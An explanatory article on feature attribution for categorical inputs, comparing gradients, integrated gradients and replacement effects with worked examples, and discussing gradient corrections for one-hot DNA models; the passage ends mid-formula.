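# Feature attribution for categorical and other non-differentiable inputs

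## What attribution measures and how categories enter a model

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model. Each method takes a model and one input and returns a score for every input feature, which shows how much that feature contributed to the output and in which direction. Developers use the scores to find out why a model made a mistake, and a doctor can use them to compare a prediction with her own judgement. Many important inputs are categorical features, which take one of a finite set of separate values, such as a word, a letter of DNA, the type of an atom or a person's occupation. Many attribution methods use the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as an input changes continuously. A word cannot change continuously into another word, so a gradient exists only after someone has chosen numbers to represent the categories.

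A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found the customer's credit standing insufficient. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of which personal data the firm had used and how (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025, a press release on the judgment). Handing over the algorithm would not be enough. The Court suggested that the firm could instead tell the customer how far the result would have changed with different data.

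Suppose such a system uses occupation, housing and years at the current address, and gives an applicant 40 points where a typical applicant gets 70. An attribution divides the 30-point difference among these inputs, for example 20 points to occupation, 8 to housing and 2 to years at the address. These scores describe the model, so 20 points for occupation does not mean that the occupation makes people default on their bills. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, lists confusing the model with the world among the main ways people misread attributions.

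### How a category becomes numbers

The simplest encoding assigns each category an integer, such as 1 for red, 2 for blue and 3 for yellow. Guo and Berkhahn (2016), in *Entity Embeddings of Categorical Variables*, point out that these numbers are only labels and don't imply that blue is bigger than red or that the average of red and yellow is blue. A model that does arithmetic on the code will still treat it as a quantity. Inria's *Encoding of categorical variables* warns about this and about a common software default that numbers categories alphabetically, so that clothing sizes become L = 0, M = 1, S = 2 and XL = 3.

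If the model is a smooth function of the code, it has a derivative with respect to the code, but that derivative depends on how the categories are numbered. For example, a model might output 2 for red, 5 for blue and 3 for yellow, and follow the parabola through those three points. If red, blue and yellow have the codes 1, 2 and 3, the slope at blue is 0.5. Swapping the codes for red and blue gives a different parabola, whose slope at blue is −5, although the output for each colour stays the same.

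Language models also start from integers. Each token (a word or piece of a word) has a number, which the model uses only to look up a row in a table. In PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, the layer that does this lookup accepts only integers. There is no row 17.5, so there is no derivative with respect to the row number. The *FAQ* for Captum, Meta's attribution library for PyTorch, recommends taking the gradient at the layer's output instead.

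A one-hot encoding avoids the false order. It gives each possible category its own position in a vector, with a 1 for the category present and 0 elsewhere, so that blue becomes (0, 1, 0). A network that accepts this vector also accepts (0, 0.9, 0) or (0.3, 0.7, 0), because its operations work on real numbers. It therefore has a derivative with respect to all three positions, including the two for colours that are absent. But neither of those other vectors is a valid input, meaning an input in which every categorical feature holds one of its possible categories.

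In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) faced this problem with a network that screens molecules for drug activity and receives each atom's type as a one-hot vector. They scaled the vectors down towards zero and conceded that the scaled vectors do not encode molecules. They defended the scaling on the grounds that the network's operations treat all inputs as continuous numbers anyway and that the scaled entries stay between 0 and 1. That is good reason to expect the network to return a number, but weaker reason to expect the number to be meaningful. They also offer an account of why the scaling seems to work, which they call speculation.

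An embedding is a vector that the network learns for each category during training and stores as a row in a table. Guo and Berkhahn predicted sales for 1,115 shops and gave each shop a vector of ten numbers, where a one-hot encoding would have needed 1,115. Training tends to place categories with similar effects on the output near one another. Guo and Berkhahn show that looking up a row is the same as multiplying the one-hot vector by the table, because the 1 selects its row and the zeros remove the others. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to a category's one-hot position is the dot product of the gradient at the embedding and that category's row. The gradient at the embedding is therefore enough to compute the one-hot derivative for every category, including those absent from the input, without running the network again.

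Differentiating at the embedding gives ten derivatives per shop, and practitioners usually add up the scores computed from them. Only 1,115 points in this ten-dimensional space represent actual shops. The same situation arises in genetics. The model in *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) receives each genetic variant as 0, 1 or 2 and looks up a learned vector for it. Gradients therefore exist only in the space of these vectors, and the attribution depends on the path taken from one vector to another.

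*From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules* (2026) describes gradient attribution as "undefined for categorical inputs" and handles those inputs with attention weights, the numbers some networks use to weight the parts of their input. That description is correct for the category itself but too strong for a one-hot vector or an embedding, where the derivative exists and software can compute it. The result is the slope of a continuous extension, a function that agrees with the model on every valid input and is also defined between them. That slope may be unrelated to the effect of changing the category.

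### Scores from replacements and scores from slopes

Write f for the output to be explained, a single number such as the probability of one class, and xᵢ for the i-th feature of the input x. The most direct score needs no gradient. Replace one category with another, keep everything else, run the model again and record the change. This is the replacement effect, written here as a loss:

Rᵢ = f(x) − f(x with x′ᵢ in place of xᵢ)

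*Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates feature ablation with a prompt about Dave, a lawyer who lives in Palm Coast, Florida. The example replaces Dave with Sarah, lawyer with doctor, and Palm Coast with Seattle. Replacing only the city would produce "Seattle, Florida", so Captum lets the user change city and state together.

The gradient is the list of partial derivatives ∂f/∂xᵢ. One backward pass through a network yields all of them at once, whereas replacement effects cost one run of the model per substitution, and this is much of the gradient's appeal. A slope is not yet a contribution, however. To get one, multiply the slope by the size of the feature, which gives gradient times input:

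GIᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

For a linear model, this is the long-standing practice of multiplying each coefficient by its feature's value. The products add up to the prediction minus the intercept, as explained in *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* on the Unofficial Google Data Science Blog. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that, for a linear model, any attribution meeting a few basic requirements must give exactly these products; for a nonlinear model, a remainder appears. With one-hot inputs, the multiplication gives every absent category a score of zero, whatever its derivative, because its entry in the vector is zero.

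Multiplying by xᵢ implicitly compares the feature with zero. The baseline, written x′, is the reference input against which a method explains the output. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define attribution relative to a baseline, arguing that people blame a cause by comparing what happened with a case in which the cause was absent. They use a black image as the baseline for images and all-zero embeddings for text. They note that no real text corresponds to these embeddings, but keep them because training tends to give unimportant words vectors with small norms, so the zero vector represents an unimportant word in the limit.

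Their method, integrated gradients, uses the average slope on the way from the baseline to the input in place of the slope at the input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here the derivative is evaluated at the point a fraction α of the way along the straight line from the baseline (α = 0) to the input (α = 1). The scores add up to the model's output at the input minus its output at the baseline, a property called completeness.

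IG₁ + IG₂ + … = f(x) − f(x′)

The proof uses g(α), the output at the point a fraction α of the way along the straight path from x′ to x. By the chain rule, the slope of g is the sum, over all features, of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) times ∂f/∂xᵢ at that point. Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 shows that g(1) − g(0), the whole change in the output, equals the sum of the scores. A curved path between the same two ends gives the same total but can divide it differently among the features.

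The choice of baseline also affects how credit is divided between features. Sarpong and Commey give the example of the product of two features, x₁x₂, at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients give each feature one half. With (1, 0), x₂ gets all the credit, because x₁ has the same value in the baseline and the input. Both results are correct because each explains the change from a different baseline.

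### Where the slope at the input fails

Take the function f(x) = 1 − e⁻ˣ, with the baseline 0 and the input 10. The output rises from 0 to 0.99995, almost all of it before x reaches 5. At x = 10 the curve is nearly flat: its slope is e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.000045, and gradient times input is 0.00045. A reader of that score would conclude that x hardly matters, although x is the only thing the output depends on. Integrated gradients give

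IG = 10 × ∫₀¹ e⁻¹⁰ᵅ dα = 1 − e⁻¹⁰ = 0.99995

which is the whole change. The name for this flattening is saturation. The slope is correct as a statement about a small step from x = 10, and it has no bearing on the distance already covered.

Real networks behave the same way. The image-recognition network Inception labelled one picture "fireboat" with a score of 0.999961, but gradient times input summed to 0.000046 over the whole picture, according to the Unofficial Google Data Science Blog. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan and colleagues varied the brightness of thirty random pictures from black to full. The score had flattened by full brightness for every picture, and by a fifth of full brightness for most. They also found that scores flattened near the input in the molecule network and in a language model whose word embeddings they scaled. The language model gave "than" a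 probability of 0.5307 after "the shareholders claimed more". The gradient score for "more" was −0.0009, while its integrated-gradients score was 0.6609, and all the integrated scores summed to 0.5322.

The small gap between 0.5307 and 0.5322 arises because computers replace the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5% of the integral, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise always comparing the sum of the scores with f(x) − f(x′). The check is needed for the function above, where 20 steps give a sum of only 0.77 if the slope is taken at the far end of each step, as in their formula, and 0.99 if it is taken at the middle. In *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which applies the method to models of the Earth system, four steps sometimes left a gap of more than 5%.

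### A small function with two switches

Two binary features, a and b, are enough to set the methods side by side. Each is either off (0) or on (1), and the model has four possible outputs:

| a | b | f(a, b) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 |

The input to explain, (1, 1), gives an output of 5, and the baseline, (0, 0), gives 0. Switching a off takes the output from 5 to 0, a replacement effect of 5. Switching b off takes it from 5 to 1, an effect of 4. The effects add up to 9, but the two outputs differ by only 5, so replacement effects lack completeness.

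On all four inputs the output equals a + 4ab, which gives one point for a alone and four more when both features are on. Switching off either feature removes those four points, so the excess comes from counting them twice. Starting from the baseline produces the opposite error. Switching on a alone adds 1 and switching on b alone adds nothing, so the two effects omit four of the five points. Features that can substitute for each other are also undercounted. If the output were 1 whenever at least one of the two was on, switching off either one at (1, 1) would change nothing, and both would score zero. Shapley values average each feature's effect over all orders of switching, and they add up to the total change in output.

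The effects of 5 and 4 each correctly describe what the model does after one change, but neither is a share of the output. A refused customer who can change only one thing may want to know exactly the effect of that change.

The table does not determine a gradient. Both a + 4ab and a² + 4ab reproduce the table, because a² equals a when a is 0 or 1, but the two formulas have different slopes at (1, 1).

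### The choices to make, in order

Sarpong and Commey hold that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. For categorical inputs, the first decisions are which output number to explain and then what counts as one feature to vary, which could be a piece of a word, a word, a phrase, or a city together with its state. Scores for word pieces and whole words are comparable only if the report states how the pieces were grouped. With one-hot inputs, the report must also make clear whether a score belongs to the feature or to one of its categories.

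A removed category can be replaced with a vector of zeros, a special mask token, another real category, or many categories in turn, with the results averaged. Miglani and colleagues recommend substitutes that fit the context and keep the input natural, because a model's output may be unreliable on text unlike its training data. A method that integrates gradients also needs a path from the original input to the substitute, and for categories the points between the two are usually not valid inputs.

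The last decision is how to check the result. Comparing the sum of the scores with f(x) − f(x′) only catches an integral with too few steps, because completeness holds for any baseline and any smooth path, including senseless ones. The comparison cannot establish faithfulness, the degree to which the scores reflect what the model computes, whether or not they look sensible to people. Sarpong and Commey therefore ask for a separate measure of faithfulness and a test of whether scrambling the model's weights or training data changes the scores. For a categorical feature, one can also replace the category and run the model once more to see whether the output changes as the gradient predicted.

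## Checking whether a gradient reflects a change of category

People who read a categorical feature's score usually want to know what would happen if a different category replaced the current one. A gradient can fail to show this in three ways. The derivative may not exist, it may describe a tiny step instead of a whole replacement, or it may depend on how the model behaves at inputs that can never occur, such as a letter of DNA that is 60% A and 40% G. Each problem has its own quick check, and a method that fixes one may not fix the others.

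### When there is no derivative

Gradients can't be taken with respect to integer codes, including those used as indices in table lookups. This failure is the easiest to catch because PyTorch raises an error when a user tries to track gradients for an integer input. To check for it, a user can follow the input through the model to the first point where it consists of real numbers, and report the scores as belonging to that point.

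In two cases, the software raises no error even though the gradient doesn't reflect a change of category. First, a programmer may convert the category codes to decimals, which produces a slope that depends on how the categories were numbered. Second, the model may round its input or compare it with a threshold, as a decision tree does. Its output then changes only in jumps, so the slope is zero wherever it exists, and the software returns zeros. If a feature scores exactly zero on every input, it is worth replacing its category once by hand to see whether the output changes.

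The derivative can also be undefined at the values that matter. Many networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which return their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, so their graph has a corner at 0. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) combines ReLUs into a detector for a whole number N. The detector's output rises from 0 at N − 1 to 1 at N, then falls back to 0 at N + 1. At N, the slope is 1 from the left and −1 from the right. PyTorch sets a ReLU's slope at its corner to 0, so it returns a slope of 1 for the detector at N, even though moving the input in either direction lowers the output.

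### When the derivative describes too small a step

Suppose a network represents the present category by the vector e and a substitute by e′. The gradient at e gives an estimate of the replacement effect, the output lost when e′ takes the place of e:

estimated effect = (e − e′) · ∇f(e)

This estimate assumes that the slope stays the same from e to e′. If the output has saturated at e, the estimate is close to zero even when the real effect is large.

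A zero gradient can still be a correct score for a categorical feature, depending on which values the feature can take. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) uses the function ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) at the input (0, 0), where the gradient is zero, and warns that a small displacement could cross the corner and change the output. But if x₁ and x₂ can only be 0 or 1, their sum never exceeds 2, so the output is 0 on every valid input and a score of zero is correct. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5), the gradient at (0, 0) is also zero, but changing either feature to 1 raises the output by 0.5, so the gradient alone can't show whether a score of zero is correct.

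To check the gradient's estimates, one can run the model on a sample of real replacements and compare the results. A DNA sequence of 200 letters has 600 possible single-letter replacements. One backward pass gives estimates for all of them, and a few dozen extra runs should show whether those estimates are accurate. If they rank the replacements correctly but get the sizes of the effects wrong, they can still help choose which replacements to run.

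Integrated gradients remove this error when only one feature changes. With e′ as the baseline, completeness makes the feature's score equal the effect of the replacement, however the model behaves between the baseline and the input. When several features change at once, only the sum of their scores is exact.

### When the derivative depends on impossible inputs

The function of two switches shows what can happen to the individual scores. The slopes of the formula a + 4ab are 1 + 4b for a and 4a for b, so the gradient at (1, 1) is (5, 4). These are exactly the replacement effects. For integrated gradients from (0, 0), both features equal t at every point of the path:

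IG for a = ∫₀¹ (1 + 4t) dt = 1 + 2 = 3

IG for b = ∫₀¹ 4t dt = 2

Now add the term 18a(1 − a)b. It is zero whenever a is 0 or 1, so the new formula gives the same output on all four valid inputs. The slopes become 1 + 4b + 18(1 − 2a)b for a and 4a + 18a(1 − a) for b. At (1, 1) the gradient is (−13, 4), and the integrals change too:

IG for a = ∫₀¹ (1 + 4t + 18(1 − 2t)t) dt = ∫₀¹ (1 + 22t − 36t²) dt = 1 + 11 − 12 = 0

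IG for b = ∫₀¹ (4t + 18t(1 − t)) dt = ∫₀¹ (22t − 18t²) dt = 11 − 6 = 5

The first formula assigns most of the credit to *a* and the second assigns it none, even though *a* is the only feature that raises the output when switched on alone. The negative gradient would imply that switching *a* off raises the output, but doing so lowers the output from 5 to 0. The two models give the same output on every valid input.

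Completeness holds in both cases, since 3 + 2 and 0 + 5 both equal the change in output. It would hold with any coefficient k in place of 18, because the scores would be 3 − k/6 and 2 + k/6, and k cancels in the sum. We can split the five points between the two scores in any way by choosing k.

The gradient of −13 is a correct slope. With b on, lowering a from 1 to about 0.64 raises the second formula's output from 5 to about 7.3, and lowering it further brings the output down to 0. Running the model at several points on the line between two categories is a quick check for this problem. A hump or dip in the output means that the slope at the end depends partly on inputs that cannot occur. A smooth climb is reassuring only about that line.

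One-hot inputs allow an even simpler hidden term. The entries at each position of a valid input sum to 1, so a model can contain the term c × (sum of the entries − 1), for any number c, without changing its output on valid inputs. The term adds c to every derivative at that position, and so adds c to the feature's gradient-times-input score. It also adds c to the feature's integrated-gradients score if the baseline is the all-zero vector. Completeness still holds, but the total rises by c, because the all-zero vector is not a valid input and the term lowers the output there by c.

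### What implementation invariance covers

The implementation invariance axiom may seem to rule this out. Sundararajan and colleagues call two networks functionally equivalent if their outputs are equal for all inputs, and require an attribution method to give such networks identical scores. They argue that training can produce different weights that compute the same function, and the explanation should not depend on which weights it produces. Gradients and integrated gradients satisfy the axiom because they depend only on the function the network computes.

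But "all inputs" here means all vectors of real numbers. At (0.5, 1), the first formula for a and b gives 2.5 and the second gives 7, so they are different functions and the axiom permits different scores for them. The axiom does not cover networks that agree on every valid input but differ elsewhere, although the practical reason for it applies just as well to them, since training might arrive at either one.

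*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) states a stronger condition, that two models must receive identical attributions if they agree on every input that can occur in the data. Its test case has two inputs, and the second is always a fixed multiple of the first, x₂ = δx₁. One model computes βx₂, and the other computes βx₂ + γ(x₂ − δx₁), where the added term is zero on all the data. Plain gradients and integrated gradients both give x₁ a score of 0 in the first model. In the second, plain gradients give it 0.25 and integrated gradients give it 0.20.

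The term 18a(1 − a)b does not affect replacement effects because they use only valid inputs. They do not generally meet the stronger condition, because a valid input may never occur in the data, such as a prompt that places Seattle in Florida. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by replacing features in many combinations, also gave x₁ scores of 0 and 0.20 in the same test. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) describes Shapley values that are computed without evaluating the model away from the data, so they are the same for any two models that agree on the data. However, these scores measure how much the model's output depends on the information a feature carries, not whether the model's formula uses the feature. An applicant's gender can receive a score even if the model never uses it, because other inputs reveal it. Whether this is a defect depends on what the reader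 wants to know.

### How far an explanation can move

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) proved in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* that, when the data lie on a smooth d-dimensional surface in a D-dimensional space, a classifier's gradient can be changed to resemble almost any target explanation. For any classifier and almost any target, there is another classifier with the same output everywhere on the surface and a gradient close to the target. With suitably scaled scores, the mean squared difference between the gradient and the target is at most d/D. This is possible because the outputs on the surface fix the slopes only in the d directions along it, leaving the other D − d slopes free.

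In the extreme case, the valid inputs are a finite set of separate points, so d is zero and the function's values at those points don't determine the slope in any direction. For example, adding k·a(1 − a)b + m·ab(1 − b) to the small function leaves its values at the four valid inputs unchanged but makes the gradient at (1, 1) equal to (5 − k, 4 − m), which can be any pair of numbers.

Anders and colleagues show how a bank could exploit this freedom. Their loan model gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1, so it discriminates heavily against women. The bank adds taxes paid as a third input, always 0.4 times income, and adds the term 1,000 × (0.4 × income − taxes) to the model's formula. This term is zero for every applicant, so no decision changes. But the weights are now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes, so gradient times input gives income and taxes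 the largest scores. Those two scores almost cancel, but that would not be obvious from a chart of the most important features.

They did the same to image classifiers, training a copy of each network to match the original's outputs while producing explanations shaped like the number 42. The manipulation worked on unseen test images and changed accuracy by about 0.2%. A single copy was enough to manipulate the results of gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients. As a remedy, they keep only the part of the gradient that points along the data. Categories are separate points, so there are no such directions until someone decides which mixtures of categories to treat as legitimate, for instance those whose entries sum to 1.

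### Whether training keeps the extension simple

The best objection to these examples is that they are all deliberate constructions, and nobody trains a network to have a hump between two categories. Networks trained by gradient descent learn the slowly varying parts of a function before the rapidly varying ones. *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (2024) summarises this tendency, known as spectral bias. A network that has learned the four outputs of the small function should therefore end up near a + 4ab, with at most a small extra term. If k is 0.6 instead of 18, a's gradient is off by 0.6 and its integrated-gradients score by only 0.1. On this view, the extension could be almost anything in principle but is nearly harmless in practice.

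Some measurements support the reply. Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, found that networks trained on one-hot DNA mostly vary along the set of vectors whose entries sum to 1, although gradients pointing away from this set still added noise. But the set contains mixtures as well as real letters, and a term like 18a(1 − a)b varies along it. The finding is therefore evidence against the hidden term c × (sum − 1), but not much evidence against humps between letters.

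Language models also behave sensibly on some mixtures. Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, fed models such as Llama 3 and Mistral vectors lying between the embeddings of two tokens. The models treated these vectors as meaningful, although such vectors had hardly ever occurred in training. But the meaning was distinct from that of either token, so a path from one word to another may accumulate gradients that reflect a meaning found in neither text. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) studied mixtures weighted by a model's own predicted probabilities and found that the model processed them almost exactly like their most probable token. If that held along a whole path between two tokens, the output would stay nearly constant around each token and change abruptly somewhere in the middle. The gradient at the token would then be far too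 small to reflect the effect of switching tokens, even though the extension was well behaved.

The theory supports the reply less than it may seem to. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023) proves that certain models, trained on only part of a set of binary inputs, favour the simplest polynomial on the rest, which are valid inputs the models have not seen. The two formulas for a and b are the same function on binary inputs, so a preference among such functions cannot distinguish between them.

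Ordinary training can also leave a large random part in the gradient. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, consider data confined to a flat subspace of the input space. Each training step moves a first-layer weight vector by some combination of the training inputs, so the component perpendicular to all of them keeps its random starting value and carries over into the gradient. One-hot sequences lie in such a subspace because the entries at each position sum to 1. For DNA sequences of 200 letters, 199 of the 800 input dimensions receive no training signal. The proof covers networks with two layers, though experiments with deeper ones gave similar results. Starting from smaller random weights or penalizing large weights shrinks the random part. Majdandzic and colleagues likewise saw more misaligned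 gradients in DNA networks that started from larger random values.

Good accuracy does not guarantee that a gradient reflects a change of category either. Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, measured how much of an image classifier's gradient lies along the data, on a scale where 1 means all of it. On a set of handwritten digits the figure was 0.31, against about 0.1 for a random vector. It rose early in training, then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely. They also proved that a classifier with no test errors can have gradients perpendicular to the data on almost half of its inputs. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) describes a related weakness, that imperceptible changes to an image can transform its explanation, and traces it to the strong curvature of the network's function.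 These results are for images, and it is unclear how much carries over to words or DNA. Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), in *WOMBAT*, built two molecular networks with equal predictions but different integrated gradients, and left open how often this happens in trained networks.

So anyone who appeals to smoothness needs evidence about the model at hand. For a plain gradient, that evidence is close agreement between estimated and real replacement effects on a fair sample of inputs. Integrated gradients need more evidence, because their path passes through points where several features are between 0 and 1 at once. For example, subtracting 180a²(1 − a)b(1 − b) from a + 4ab adds a term that is zero whenever either feature is 0 or 1. The term therefore has no effect when only one feature is replaced, even at the points along the way, and the gradient at (1, 1) is still (5, 4). But integrated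 gradients give (0, 5), because the term moves three points of attribution from a to b.

A more direct test is to train several copies of the model from different random starts, confirm that they agree on valid inputs, and compare their attributions. If the scores vary much more than the outputs do, training has not determined how the model behaves away from valid inputs, and any one copy's scores depend partly on its starting weights. Agreement among the copies is weaker evidence, because they could all have the same hump away from valid inputs.

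## Correcting gradients on one-hot inputs in DNA models

DNA is a good test case for gradients because researchers can check them against the effect of every single-letter replacement. Each position in a sequence holds one of four letters (A, C, G or T), so a sequence of L letters has only 3L such replacements, all of them valid inputs. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 49,999 replacements for each token. Running the model on all 3L sequences is called in silico mutagenesis, after the laboratory experiment in which geneticists make every possible mutation to a stretch of DNA and measure the effects. An early example, *Basset* (2016), gives each position a loss score for the largest drop any replacement causes in the model's prediction and a gain score for the largest rise.

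The method is fast only for short sequences, because a longer sequence needs more runs and each run takes longer. Sasse, Chikina and Mostafavi (2024), in *Quick and effective approximation of in silico saturation mutagenesis experiments*, found that it took 3.3 seconds for ten sequences of 251 letters and 1.7 hours for ten of 20,000 letters. Estimating the same effects from gradients took 0.13 and 0.75 seconds, respectively. The method is even less practical for models of whole genomes. Reynolds and Pan (2025), in *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, predicted people's height from more than half a million genetic variants. Each variant has two alternative values, so a full set of replacements for one person would take over a million runs.

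### Subtracting the mean over the four letters

The vectors with no negative entries and a sum of 1, such as the mixture (0.6, 0, 0.4, 0), form a simplex. For the four DNA letters, this is a tetrahedron with the real letters at its corners. The data do not determine the slope perpendicular to the simplex, so Majdandzic and colleagues proposed in 2023 to remove that part of the gradient.

Write G = (G_A, G_C, G_G, G_T) for the four slopes at one position. A step along the simplex keeps the sum of the entries constant. The perpendicular direction is therefore the one in which all four entries grow equally, and its unit vector is n = ½(1, 1, 1, 1). The part of G in that direction is

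(G · n)n = ¼(G_A + G_C + G_G + G_T)(1, 1, 1, 1) = (μ, μ, μ, μ)

where μ is the mean of the four slopes. Removing it means subtracting the mean from each slope, which takes one line of code. For proteins, the mean runs over 20 amino acids.

If the slopes for A, C, G and T at one position are (2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.4), subtracting their mean of 2.1 gives corrected slopes of (0, −0.2, −0.1, 0.3). When the sequence has an A there, gradient times input falls from 2.1 to 0, so the position no longer looks important. When it has a T, the score falls from 2.4 to 0.3.

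The correction changes the scores of individual letters but not the first-order estimate of a mutation's effect. For replacing A with T, the estimated change in output is 2.4 − 2.1 = 0.3 with the original slopes and 0.3 − 0 = 0.3 with the corrected ones. The two estimates match for any pair of letters because μ cancels in the subtraction, so anyone who only wants to predict the effects of mutations can do without the correction.

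The results of in silico mutagenesis form a table with four rows and L columns. *Global importance analysis* (2021) subtracts the original prediction from every entry, which leaves zeros for the letters present. To score those letters, researchers often subtract the mean over the four letters instead, as *Decoding exon inclusion in the human brain reveals more divergent splicing mechanisms* (2026) does. Sasse and colleagues proved that the corrected gradient is the first-order estimate of this centred table, so a corrected score compares a letter with the average letter at its position. A letter can therefore score zero even if mutating it would change the output. In the example, C and G would lower the output by 0.2 and 0.1 and T would raise it by 0.3, so the changes cancel and A scores 0.

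The function of two switches shows which faults the correction repairs. With a encoded as two entries, a₀ for off and a₁ for on, and b encoded the same way, a + 4ab becomes a₁ + 4a₁b₁. When both switches are on, the slopes for (a₀, a₁) are (0, 5), and the corrected slopes are (−2.5, 2.5). Both pairs correctly predict that switching a off lowers the output by 5. Adding the hidden term c × (a₀ + a₁ − 1) changes the slopes to (c, 5 + c), and the correction restores (−2.5, 2.5) for any c. If we instead add a hump between the two categories, 18a₀a₁b₁, the slopes become (18, 5) and the corrected slopes are (6.5, −6.5). Both pairs wrongly predict that switching a off raises the output by 13, because the hump changes the slope along the simplex, which the correction leaves unchanged.

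With integrated gradients, the effect of the correction depends on the baseline. If the baseline is all zeros, subtracting the mean slope changes the sum of the scores, so users should compare that sum with f(x) − f(x′) before they correct. If every entry of the baseline is 0.25, the path stays on the simplex and the factors xᵢ − x′ᵢ at each position sum to zero, so the correction doesn't change any position's total.

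### Testing the correction

Majdandzic and colleagues tested the correction on 20,000 artificial sequences of 200 letters, planted with motifs, the short patterns that particular proteins bind to. Sequences in the positive class contained three to five motifs from a small pool for five proteins, and the others contained motifs from a pool of 100. They trained four convolutional networks to tell the classes apart, each from 50 random starts, and compared the attribution maps with the known motif positions using three measures of similarity. The correction consistently improved the maps for plain gradients, integrated gradients and two methods that average gradients, one over altered inputs and one over several baselines.

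This is good evidence that the correction removes noise, although the test compares the maps with the planted motifs rather than with what each network computed. If a network had learned to rely on something other than the motifs, a faithful map would look wrong.

They also measured the angle α between the gradient and the simplex at each position:

sin α = (G · n) / |G|

For the slopes (2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.4), the angle is 85°, so nearly the whole gradient points off the simplex. In the trained networks, about 5–15% of positions in a sequence had angles above 60°, 10–20% above 45° and 20–40% above 30°. Networks trained on real protein-binding data gave similar figures. The correction helped most where the angles were large. It improved scores inside motifs and lowered spurious scores outside them.

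The angles are weak evidence that training keeps slopes along the simplex. Majdandzic and colleagues concluded that the networks mostly vary along the simplex because the angles cluster around zero, but the angles of random directions in four dimensions do too. About 6% of these random angles are above 60°, 18% above 45° and 39% above 30°, which is close to what the networks showed.

The evidence from real DNA is also weaker than the evidence from artificial sequences. Nobody knows the correct map for a real sequence, so for ten protein-binding datasets the researchers used the average map of 50 networks as a stand-in. Averaging cancels whatever varies from one random start to the next, so removing a random component will tend to bring a single map closer to the average. For three other kinds of data, they judged the maps by eye. In at least one case, a model of enhancers (stretches of DNA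 that increase a gene's activity), they chose examples that had large angles and whose motifs looked compelling after correction.

They note that the change can be slight even where the angle is large, and that many large angles occur at positions with low scores, where the correction makes little visible difference. The largest changes come where all four slopes have the same sign, as in the example above. The correction doesn't remove other sources of noise. In silico mutagenesis doesn't need it. They recommend always applying the correction to gradients, since they rarely saw it make a map look worse.

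### Estimating every replacement from one gradient

The first-order estimate of replacing letter j with letter b at position i is

estimated change = ∂f/∂x_ib − ∂f/∂x_ij

This is the estimated replacement effect with its sign reversed, because geneticists record the change in the output and not the loss.

Sasse and colleagues measured its accuracy with a network that predicts how open a 251-letter stretch of DNA is to proteins in 81 types of mouse immune cell. They compared estimated and real effects for 9,158 stretches from a chromosome the network had not seen in training. This gave 741,798 correlations, one for each stretch in each cell type. The average was 0.7, and 87% were at least 0.6.

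They argue that this is accurate enough, because the real replacement effects of two copies of the network, trained from different random starts, had a correlation of only 0.58. That is a fair argument for a biologist who wants to learn about DNA and would distrust any result that a second copy did not reproduce. It is less relevant to someone who has to explain one particular model. With a correlation of 0.7, a straight-line fit to the estimates leaves about half of the variation in that model's real effects unexplained (1 − 0.7² = 0.51), however much a second copy would differ.

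The estimates were often better for models that predicted less accurately. Gradients matched replacement effects most closely in networks trained on only 5% of the data. During training, the correlation between the two peaked at 0.85 after seven passes through the data and had fallen to 0.71 by the eleventh, when the network predicted best. Sasse and colleagues suspect that networks learn simple, nearly linear rules first and nonlinear ones later. Architecture also matters, since a version built from ReLUs predicted just as well as the standard network but had a correlation of only 0.61.

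They also suggest using large errors in the estimates to find letters that interact strongly. But letters can interact without causing an error. In a + 4ab, the two switches interact strongly, yet the gradient gives both replacement effects exactly because the output changes in a straight line when either switch moves alone. An error occurs only if the output bends between the old letter and the new one. Networks may produce many of their interactions through such bends, but small errors do not show that the letters act independently.

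### Moving part of the way towards a mutation

Valencia and Hendrix (2023), in *Improving deep models of protein-coding potential with a Fourier-transform architecture*, tried to improve on the first-order estimate with integrated gradients. Their networks take an RNA molecule of up to 1,200 letters (RNA has U in place of T) and predict whether cells translate it into a protein. One network was trained only to classify. Another was also trained to output the beginning of the protein, and this extra task raised the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) from 0.911 to 0.961.

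Their method, mutation-directed integrated gradients, estimates the effect of mutating any position to letter b by moving the whole sequence part of the way towards one made only of b. The path starts at the input x and ends at

β × poly(b) + (1 − β) × x

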